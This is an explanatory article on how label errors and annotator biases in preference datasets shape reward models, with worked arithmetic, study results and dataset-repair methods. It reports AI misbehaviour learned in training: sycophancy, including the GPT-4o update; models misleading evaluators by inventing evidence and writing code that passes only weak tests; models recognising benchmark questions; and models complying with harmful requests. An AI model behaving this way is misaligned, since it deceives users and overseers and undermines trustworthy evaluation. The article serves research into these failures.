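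In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of A's share divided by B's. The errors reduce it from log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, to log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. A still scores higher. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a general formula for ratings of single answers that works equally well for pairs:

observed share for A = (1 − a − b) × true share for A + b

Here a is the chance that a label for A turns into one for B, and b is the chance of the reverse. If a and b are equal and below 50%, the answer that careful judges prefer always keeps its lead.

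The lead shrinks most where the preference was clearest.

| Careful judges who prefer A | Score gap without errors | Observed share with 25% reversed | Score gap with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 |

If a quarter of the labels are reversed, the learned reward gap between two answers can't exceed log(0.75 / 0.25), or 1.10, even if every careful judge prefers the same one. The reward model therefore underestimates how bad the worst answers are. Suppose a starting policy gives answers A and B equally often, and 99% of careful judges prefer A. With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.5, a perfectly optimised policy would give B about once in 10,000 answers if the labels were clean, but about once in ten with the errors. A smaller β would make B rarer, but it would also let the policy drift further from the starting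 policy in every other respect.

Experiments confirm that models can learn from very noisy labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reversed 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF and used DPO to train a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Human judges still preferred its answers to those of a model with only supervised tuning in about 63% of comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the accuracy of reward models trained on HelpSteer2 declined gradually as random label noise increased, then faster once the noise reached 75%. Accuracy fell more in harder categories than in easy ones.

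A model can learn the correct preference from similar pairs even when it also trains on an isolated labeling error. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, a Google study, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on HH-RLHF with DPO. They tracked 3,869 training pairs whose labels an AI judge considered wrong. After training, the model agreed with the recorded label on only 41% of these pairs, compared with 71% of pairs whose labels seemed correct.

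### When the errors lean one way

Suppose 60% of careful judges prefer A, the shorter of two answers. Annotators who should choose A instead choose B for its length 30% of the time, but nobody makes the opposite mistake. In the formula, a is 0.3 and b is 0, so A's observed share is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. The correct score gap is 0.41 in A's favour, but the reward model learns a gap of 0.32 in B's favour.

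Only 18% of the labels in this example are wrong, fewer than in the random case, yet they reverse the order. The same bias would reverse every pair in which a majority of careful judges, but fewer than about 71%, prefer the shorter answer. A larger dataset with the same bias would give a more precise estimate of the 42% but would not correct the error.

Which prompts the errors affect also matters. In a hypothetical dataset, half the prompts are easy, with 90% of careful judges agreeing, and half are hard, with 60% agreeing. Random errors affect 25% of all labels in both rows below.

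| How the errors are distributed | Observed majority on easy prompts | Observed majority on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on every prompt | 70% | 55% |
| 10% on easy prompts, 40% on hard ones | 82% | 52% |

The number of labels needed to identify a majority grows roughly with the inverse square of its lead over 50%. If the lead on hard prompts falls from five points to two, a developer needs about six times as many labels for them. If annotators are guessing on those prompts, no number of labels will identify the better answer. If most of them prefer the wrong answer, the reward model learns the wrong order. The easy prompts gain little in return, because their order was already clear.

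Errors seem to concentrate on difficult comparisons. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of spoken and written answers, compared individual ratings with the choice of a whole panel. One person's rating matched the panel's winner on 76% to 78% of prompts where AI ratings of the answers were furthest apart, but on 49% to 52% where the AI ratings were closest. Pan and colleagues give examples of an easy and a difficult comparison. If a user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and one answer says 2 PM, nearly everyone will spot the mistake. But if one answer offers practical help and the other sympathy, annotators may well disagree.

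Comparisons also get harder as a policy improves, which a figure for average label accuracy can hide.

People can also corrupt comparison labels deliberately, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) mentions, and this too can change a model's behaviour.

### How many labels are wrong

Published estimates of the share of wrong labels in public datasets range from about 1% to nearly 50%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest range, using Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that contradict a classifier's confident predictions.

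| Dataset | Source of the labels | Examples checked | Flagged as possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Forum votes | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The two highest figures are probably not error rates, because they partly measure how hard the labels are to predict. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of examples in the table, so Cleanlab seems to have judged each answer separately. But many chosen answers in the red-team part are harmful. A classifier that sees only one of these answers may reasonably predict that it was rejected, and Cleanlab would then flag a correct label. If the text of an answer gave no clue to its label, a classifier would disagree with about half the labels, which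 is close to the figure for Stanford Human Preferences.

A more direct method is to have a capable model reread the comparisons. Song and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check 1,490 randomly selected training records from HH-RLHF. They showed it each record beside a similar one whose label seemed to conflict, and it flagged 14.9% of the selected records as faulty. It also flagged 18.4% of a random sample from the test set as faulty.

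These figures depend on how strict the judge is. Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the test-set audit. Gemini had identified 191 errors, mostly among records that a filter had marked as suspicious. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 of them, but all three confirmed only 38. All three reached the same verdict on 48% of the pairs they examined. The models may also share biases, so even unanimous verdicts could be wrong.

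Errors in a test set penalise models for giving the better answer. Three language models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of the full HH-RLHF test set, and on 73% to 83% of the examples that Gemini had identified as errors. But correcting the suspect training labels raised a model's accuracy on the original test by only about half a percentage point, so those labels had probably done limited damage on average.

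The choice of standard matters for UltraFeedback too. Cleanlab flagged 6% of its examples, but *Helpful or Safe?* reports much more disagreement when other reward models scored 500 random pairs. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the recorded order on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed on only 45.2%. The recorded order seems to favour helpfulness where it conflicts with safety, so some labels would be correct if judged on helpfulness but wrong if judged on safety. The 45.2% figure therefore doesn't mean that more than half the labels are wrong.

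The difficulty of predicting which answer annotators chose is another indirect clue about label errors. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on HH-RLHF. None scored above 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of chosen from rejected answers. Wrong labels would lower the score, but so would annotators with different tastes and answers that differ only subtly.

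### The UltraFeedback scoring fault

Some errors arise after the judging is over. In UltraFeedback's first release, in 2023, some of the worst answers had top scores. GPT-4 had written a critique of each answer and given it an overall score from 1 to 10. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the chosen answers by score and noticed that many with a 10 were poor and had highly negative critiques. It found hundreds of cases, reported the fault and narrowed the search to about 2,000 problematic examples.

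UltraFeedback's maintainers later explained that 2,628 answers had received a 10, though many should have received a 1. In December 2023 they corrected the scores using GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Answers with very low ratings got a 1, and those with very high ratings kept their 10. For answers in between, they had a model score the original critique again.

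The fault affected about 1% of the dataset's roughly 256,000 answers, but it had a larger effect on training because the highest-scoring answer to a prompt usually became the chosen one. Up to 4% of the 64,000 prompts could therefore have had a bad answer marked as chosen. These errors also don't cancel out, since they can only promote poor answers.

Argilla built new pairs from the separate ratings without waiting for the correction, and used them to train its own model, Notus. The company had found the fault by reading examples, and average scores would not have shown it.

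### Annotators who use chatbots

Workers paid for their own judgment may submit a chatbot's instead. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to see whether workers had pasted in text and used a classifier to identify machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

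In a larger follow-up, about 30% of workers used one when nothing discouraged them. Asking them not to and making text harder to copy roughly halved the rate.

Both studies date from 2023 and involved writing. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious, so workers may be tempted to use a chatbot, whereas clicking on one of two answers takes less effort. But many annotators also have to write prompts or justify their choices, and when someone copies a chatbot's choice, there is no text for a classifier to examine. The figures show that the problem exists but do not measure how common it is in preference data.

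If several annotators paste the same pair into the same chatbot, they will tend to agree. A developer could mistake their agreement for evidence of careful work. The dataset would also pick up the chatbot's biases, which differ from people's.

### Length, lists and jargon

Longer answers are often better because they contain more useful information, but a reward model can learn to reward the length instead. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer answers accounted for much of the improvement in reward during RLHF. Replacing the reward model with a reward based only on length still produced most of RLHF's gains over the starting policy.

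To separate length from content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, created pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature. A language model first rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, the other side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict was the standard.

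Four open reward models trained on the Skywork collection preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the padded one 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the choices of the models in the study conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

The reward models' strongest preference was for lists, but it conflicted with the human majority least often, about 15% of the time, because people usually liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time. A strong preference isn't necessarily a mistake, so developers need to compare it with what people want before correcting it.

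Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 Skywork training pairs. When only one answer had a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Some of the imbalance may reflect real quality, since a list suits a request for instructions. But if the answers differed in nothing else, 65.5% would correspond to a score gap of 0.64. In the earlier example, a smaller advantage, 0.5, raised the share of answers with compliments from 1% to 60%.

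Another reward model labelled the Magpie pairs that make up most of the Skywork collection, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the chosen answers as human choices. That model's bias toward lists may therefore have passed through the labels to the reward models trained on them. The collection's OffsetBias pairs were meant to counter a preference for longer answers but evidently did not remove it.

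The pattern varies across datasets. In their 2026 study of HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra gave their models four extra measurements: length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt, and whether the answer was a refusal. The best result rose from below 0.74 to 0.84. Each measurement had only a weak effect alone, and combinations mattered more. A long refusal and an equally long recipe can get opposite labels, so a length penalty would not remove this kind of bias.

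### Agreement with the user

Flattery can mean praising the user or endorsing what the user already believes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) mainly studied the second in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected an answer's chance of being chosen, with the others held constant.

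Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer annotators preferred. They also tended to prefer more truthful answers. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same dataset.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user confidently stated one. The reward model scored a persuasive, flattering answer that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. People also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

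The brief corrections lost partly because they were less helpful, so the 95% figure doesn't reflect only a preference for agreement. The comparison with fuller corrections is fairer, and it suggests that annotators and reward models accept flattery most often when the error is hard to recognise, which is also where random errors do the most damage.

Newer research also examines flattery on personal questions, not just factual ones. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the model more and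 rated its answers as better. If they had been annotators, they would have labeled the harmful answers as the better ones.

*ELEPHANT* (2025), a related study led by Cheng, found that preference datasets reward this kind of validation. When presented with a moral conflict from each side in turn, models told both parties they were in the right in 48% of cases.

AI judges seem to favor outright praise more than people do. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, human judges showed no overall preference, choosing the more flattering answer about half the time. The reward models chose it at a similar rate. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Switching from human labels to AI feedback could therefore make flattery worse. However, the flattery in the rewritten answers was rather blatant (one told a user "You're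 absolutely right to ask about exercise!"), and people may be more susceptible to subtler praise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

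The changes in the update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of customer feedback and of ChatGPT's memory, and fresher data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers and had probably increased the flattery.

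This explanation fits the arithmetic of a combined reward. Suppose the main reward is 0.5 lower for a flattering answer than for a frank one, and the reward from ratings is 1 higher. If the ratings have a fifth of the weight and the main reward has the rest, the flattering answer's total is 0.2 lower. If the ratings have two fifths, its total is 0.1 higher, so changing only the weights makes the policy learn the opposite behaviour. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published neither the weights nor the scores.

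OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but a test of what users like can't detect a model that pleases them too much. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add such tests and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

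OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. It had seen cases in which memory made the flattery worse, but no evidence that memory did so broadly. It did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from user ratings. The episode is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to flattery, but weak evidence that they were the main cause. OpenAI's contractors were still working on the problem in 2026, after the update.

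### Confident answers that are wrong

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write more or less assertive answers, then asked people to mark the errors. An assertive tone led people to see fewer factual errors than there were. Preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The study found early signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

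*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) attached stated confidence levels to answers and found that reward models, too, tended to favour high confidence whether or not the answer was good. A policy trained on these scores earns more reward by sounding certain, even when it's guessing.

A study of HelpSteer2, a recent dataset, hints that raters still give high scores to polished answers that contain errors. Song and colleagues used a filter to pick 70 suspicious answers from those with the top helpfulness rating, and paired each with a similar answer that had scored poorly. An AI judge found that both answers had the same flaw in 18 of the 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 in a random control group. The flaws included invented citations, wrong dates and ignored formatting instructions. Song and colleagues suggest that raters favour fluent, well-formatted fabrications, though they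 didn't test this.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a policy trains against evaluators who make mistakes. They tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated imperfect human judgment. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the true answers.

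RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs. After training, the question-answering model more often invented or selectively quoted evidence and built coherent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tended to try but failed more thorough ones.

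Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but training can reward them for it. Suppose an evaluator accepts every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones. A policy can raise its reward by getting more answers right or by getting more of its wrong answers accepted. If the task is beyond its ability, it can only do the second.

The experiment used small models and strict time limits, so the percentages may not apply to current systems or to annotators with more time. Developers have also moved much of their training in mathematics and programming to automatic checks. Tone doesn't affect these checks, but the programming result shows that a policy can exploit a weak test much as it exploits a hurried reader. Human or AI judgment is often still the only practical source of labels for medical advice, history or summaries of long documents.

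### Reddit votes and factual accuracy

Votes on internet forums combine several of these biases. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) tested whether a model could learn these biases from the reward alone. They trained a Llama reward model with 1 billion parameters on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 Reddit communities. A comment counted as successful if it earned at least 40% of the score of the comment above it. The reward model predicted success correctly 71% of the time.

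Scott and Roberts then used it to tune six language models, each in two ways. One version was tuned on Reddit conversations and the other only on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. They measured accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, on which scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on ordinary chats | Tuned on Reddit conversations |
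|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

All six models became less truthful after tuning on ordinary chats. After tuning on Reddit conversations, three got worse and three improved, although the study's abstract reports a decline in every condition. The improvements may not be real gains. Pythia 70M and Pythia 1B differ greatly in size but ended with almost identical scores, which could mean that tuning damaged them in the same way.

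The ordinary-chat result suggests that the reward caused the problem, because those models received no Reddit posts. General forgetting is a less likely cause, since the same six models lost at most one percentage point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Scott and Roberts conclude that the votes themselves favor popularity over accuracy. A stronger test would have tuned the same models with a different reward model, because reinforcement learning with any small, imperfect reward model might lower TruthfulQA scores.

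The reward also had some good effects. With ordinary chats, all six models became slightly better at recognising humour, and five produced less toxic text. Sycophancy also fell in five models, though the change was not statistically significant. Forum votes evidently contain useful information about tone, even though they do not reflect factual accuracy.

In a further experiment, Scott and Roberts gave the reward model each comment's community and posting time. This made it three to four percentage points better at predicting votes, but Falcon 1B behaved worse when trained with it. The original reward model had lowered Falcon 1B's sycophancy score from 0.48 to 0.38, whereas the new one raised it to 0.59. Falcon 1B's toxicity score also more than doubled, from 0.041 to 0.100. Pythia 1B did not clearly get worse. The community and time of day help to predict how many votes a comment will get,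 but they don't indicate whether the comment is any good.

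## Inspecting and repairing a preference dataset

Argilla found the UltraFeedback fault by reading answers, and the auditors of Anthropic's dataset sorted about 4,200 conversations by hand. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of pairs, and readers who look for known faults will miss unexpected ones. Researchers have built tools that automatically list the recurring differences between chosen and rejected answers. A developer can use the list to predict what a model will learn, then change the labels, the pairs or the training.

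### Finding the differences between answers

Movva and colleagues start with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They embed both answers in a pair and subtract one list from the other. The resulting 1,536 numbers describe how the answers differ, but people can't interpret them.

They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a network that learns to rebuild each input from only a few of its internal features, which pushes every feature towards representing a pattern that recurs across the data. Theirs has 32 features and uses about four per pair. A feature's value is positive if the first answer shows the pattern more and negative if the second does.

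The features are still unnamed, so GPT-5 looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then judges 300 other pairs by that description, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the judgments correlate with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features passed this test in a typical dataset.

The last step uses the labels in a regression that estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant. This change in win rate is the first answer's chance of winning when it shows the feature more, minus its chance when the second answer shows it more. If a feature has a change of −31 points and the answers are otherwise evenly matched, the answer that shows the feature more wins about 34.5% of the time and the other wins 65.5%.

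Movva and colleagues checked the features against the reasons that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. An AI judge matched 60% of those reasons to at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly selected inactive ones. The features also predicted choices, achieving on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, but 30% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, so a short list of features leaves out much of what a reward model can learn from that dataset.

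The method also cannot reliably detect factual errors, because embeddings rarely capture whether an answer is correct. Movva and colleagues therefore removed questions with objectively right answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. The method can show that annotators liked a confident tone, but not that the confident answer was wrong.

### What a dataset can measure

The naming steps need no labels, so a developer can find out which preferences a dataset could reveal before paying anyone to choose between answers. PRISM and Community Alignment show why this is useful. Both projects asked people to start conversations guided by their values, but the answers in one dataset vary in different ways from those in the other.

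PRISM took answers from 21 models. When a question is about abortion or religion, often one answer gives information and another declines to. The answers also vary in tone and style. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with diverse values, so its answers share a style but differ in content. For example, one may stress environmental issues and another practical steps, or one may be optimistic and another critical.

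A reward model can therefore learn from PRISM's labels how people want a chatbot to handle a controversial question, but it can learn less about which values they want in the answer. Community Alignment's labels are more useful for learning those values.

### Preferences that conflict

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and found that most preferences were specific to a single dataset. Annotators generally liked direct answers and structured formatting but disagreed about much else.

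| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
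| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose where the other answer uses lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The sharpest conflict is over refusals. LMArena visitors voted against them. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that the losing answer had correctly refused a toxic request, while the winner had often produced unsafe content. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had instructions to judge harm, tended to favor refusals.

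Developers often train on a mixture of datasets, and the ordinary pairwise loss cannot represent a disagreement between them. If the two refusal figures are treated as measuring the same thing, which is only roughly true, a refusal wins about 34.5% of comparisons in LMArena and 57% in HH-RLHF. If each dataset supplied half the relevant pairs, refusals would win about 46% overall, and the reward model would score them slightly below compliance. Refusals would score higher only if LMArena supplied less than about 31% of those pairs. The proportions of the mixture would therefore determine whether the model scores refusing a harmful request above complying with it, even if the developer had chosen those proportions for some other reason.

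A reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it need not average the preferences. It could learn to score refusals higher for prompts that look like Anthropic's and compliance higher for prompts that look like LMArena's. A user's wording might then determine which group of annotators' preferences the model reflects.

The sustainability result shows how easily one can misread a feature. The examples suggest that annotators disliked irrelevant mentions of the environment. In one, a beginner asked for help building a website, and the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn to penalise the subject itself, including in answers to questions about the environment.

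Movva and colleagues caution that their method finds correlations and can't establish what caused a choice. Correlations are enough to predict problems, because a reward model will use any feature that predicts the labels. They are a weaker basis for repairing the dataset, since a change aimed at one feature may also alter other features correlated with it.

### Starting from a list of traits

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, take a more direct approach. They begin with a list of named traits, and a language model decides which answer in each pair shows each trait more. They then compare those decisions with the annotators' choices using a measure called strength:

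strength = agreement beyond chance × share of pairs to which the trait applies

Agreement beyond chance ranges from −1 to 1. In 10,000 LMArena comparisons from 2024, voters most favoured structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16). Factual correctness scored 0.11 and confidence 0.10. Refusing scored only −0.05, which seems to contradict the 31-point penalty.

The two results are compatible because strength depends on how often a trait occurs. Suppose that one answer refuses in 10% of pairs, and that the refusing answer loses three quarters of those comparisons. Agreement beyond chance is then −0.5, and strength is −0.05. A developer who sorted traits by strength might overlook refusal because its value is near zero, although refusal matters a great deal when a user asks for something dangerous. Win rates, by contrast, ignore how often a trait occurs, so they can make a rare quirk look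 important.

Findeis and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs of answers. The preference for longer answers had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels and 0.38 in GPT-4 Turbo's labels. Because everyone judged the same answers, the differences must come from the judges. Replacing the expert labels with cheaper ones would therefore have strengthened the preference for length.

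A fixed list can't reveal a trait that nobody thought to include. Findeis and colleagues also use a language model to propose traits from the pairs, a technique they call Inverse Constitutional AI. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own method on five datasets. Of the top 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs predicted the labels, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers but was better at stating broad principles. The features the two methods found only partly overlapped.

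### Reversing a thousand labels

After finding the preference against refusals, Movva and colleagues tried to remove it. They ranked the LMArena pairs by the strength of the feature, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the result. The two LMArena releases they used contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so they changed only a small fraction of the labels.

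They tested the reward model on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where it has to give the best of several answers the highest score and guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Accuracy was 8.9% with the original labels and 46.2% after 1,000 reversals. This gain of 37 percentage points is the "37%" safety gain in the study's abstract. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the repaired model, so the figure doesn't measure how much safer a chatbot would become.

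The original score was far below chance, so training on the votes had made the reward model score unsafe answers above safe ones. The repair corrected much of this problem, but the model still failed on more than half of the questions. Its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, did not change significantly.

Reversing labels replaces the voters' judgment with the developer's, and a developer can easily reverse too many. One answer refuses more than the other in 16% of LMArena pairs, and some of those refusals must be needless. Reversing the labels on all of these pairs would reward a model for refusing harmless requests. Movva and colleagues limited the risk by changing labels only in the most extreme cases, but they report no separate measure of over-refusal.

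The same votes determine chatbots' positions on LMArena's leaderboard. After the 1,000 reversals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points, and the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. An unsafe preference in the votes can therefore distort the evaluation of models as well as their training.

### What the Dolci dataset teaches

Bhalla and colleagues went further and checked their predictions by training models. They studied Dolci, a set of 259,922 preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI built for its open Olmo 3 models. They applied a sparse autoencoder to the internal activations of the language model they were about to train, so the autoencoder's features correspond to concepts the model already represents. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, and the researchers grouped those that tend to occur together.

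Developers can search a preference dataset in two ways. One is to collect pairs whose answers have similar content and test which features appear more often in the chosen answers. The other is to collect pairs with similar prompts and test how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. The second search matters for behaviour that is right in one context and wrong in another. A developer who knows only that refusals are more common among chosen answers can't tell whether the data reward refusing to give bomb-making instructions or refusing to give ordinary advice.

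To test the predictions, the researchers compared a Llama model's answers before and after it trained on Dolci with DPO. Predictions from the search by answers explained about 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed, while those from the search by prompts explained 58%. Many groups of prompts each make up only about 0.1% of the dataset, and 260 pairs may be too few to change a model noticeably.

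The search by answers found many pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. As predicted, models complied with harmful requests more often after DPO than before, though they also refused fewer harmless ones. Some of Dolci's labels come from the rule that Geng and colleagues tested, which marks a stronger model's answer as better. The rule ignores safety, so it might reward a stronger model's answer that complies with an unsafe request, but Bhalla and colleagues did not test this explanation.

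The search by prompts found four stranger habits, all of which became more common after training:

- flattering users who propose speculative physics theories
- writing fan fiction on taboo or illicit themes
- recognising which benchmark a question comes from
- adding links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive subjects

Like the leaked RewardBench prompts, the benchmark habit matters because a model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with a user.

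### Planting a trait and taking it out

To test whether a developer can prevent such learning, Bhalla and colleagues first planted traits of their own. These included overconfidence (sweeping claims with no admission of doubt), formality, cheerfulness, a refusal to take sides and a habit of working the word "goblin" into explanations.

For each trait, the researchers wrote new answers to about 5% of Dolci's prompts, producing 13,680 pairs in which the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. They also rewrote 87,000 answers in the data for supervised tuning, which comes before DPO, because some traits were otherwise too rare for DPO to reinforce. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters picked up every trait, and in the goblin experiment about half of its answers to one set of test questions mentioned goblins. Because the supervised data was changed too, the result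 doesn't show that altering 5% of preference pairs is enough to instill a trait.

They then repeated the DPO stage with four corrections:

- **Filtering** removes the material that teaches the trait, either whole pairs or individual words.
- **Prompting during training**, or inoculation prompting, adds an instruction that asks for the trait. The model can attribute its overconfidence to the instruction, which is absent when people use the model.
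- **Steering** shifts the model's internal activations towards the trait during training. The trait is then already present, so the model has less need to learn it.
- **Adjusting the reward** subtracts a measure of the trait from each answer's score.

The effect of the last of these can be calculated from the formula for the best policy. In the compliments example, with β at 0.1, a score advantage of 0.5 raised the share of answers containing compliments from 1% to 60%. Subtracting 0.4 from the score of every answer with a compliment leaves an advantage of 0.1, and the share falls to 2.7%. Subtracting 0.7 instead turns the advantage into a penalty of 0.2 and makes compliments rarer than they were before training. A developer can also encourage a habit by adding to the score.

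All four corrections reduced the planted traits. Filtering individual words was the least reliable for broad traits such as formality, which don't depend on any particular word. Word filtering worked much better on real formatting habits, including bold text, emojis and tables. On those habits, word filtering and reward adjustment did best overall.

When the researchers targeted one habit in the formatting tests, such as bold text, the others usually declined as well, because the detector had learned to recognise formatted text in general. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features were more precise but removed less of the targeted habit.

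### Where the corrections failed

Refusals were a harder test because the aim was to reverse what the model learned from Dolci about harmful requests without making it refuse harmless ones. Adjusting the reward came closest to this aim across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Filtering could stop the model from learning to comply with harmful requests, but the model couldn't learn more caution than the remaining data contained. Prompting during training gave no consistent improvement, so Bhalla and colleagues left it out of the results.

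The researchers first applied steering to the chosen answers. After training, the internal direction they had used to produce refusals unexpectedly had less effect on the model. They suggest that the model had learned to work around the steering. Applying it to the rejected answers, some of which were proper refusals, worked better.

None of the methods reliably corrected all four of the stranger habits. The best method for each habit made it less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Bhalla and colleagues deleted the fan fiction pairs that matched certain patterns, but DPO still made the fan fiction habit more common. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised tuning data, and suspect that ordinary fan fiction among the remaining pairs reinforced what the model had already learned from those examples.

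Cleaning the preference pairs can't remove a fault that comes mainly from an earlier stage of training. General sycophancy was another example. The model was already highly sycophantic before DPO, and a stronger adjustment to the reward damaged its other abilities without making it much less sycophantic.

### Filtering by people, models and score gaps

A developer who can't name the fault in advance needs a more general filter. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues had people verify the labels on part of the 40-million-pair pool and had language models use those labels as guidance for judging the rest. The resulting reward models had at most 8 billion parameters but achieved the best results of their time on seven benchmarks.

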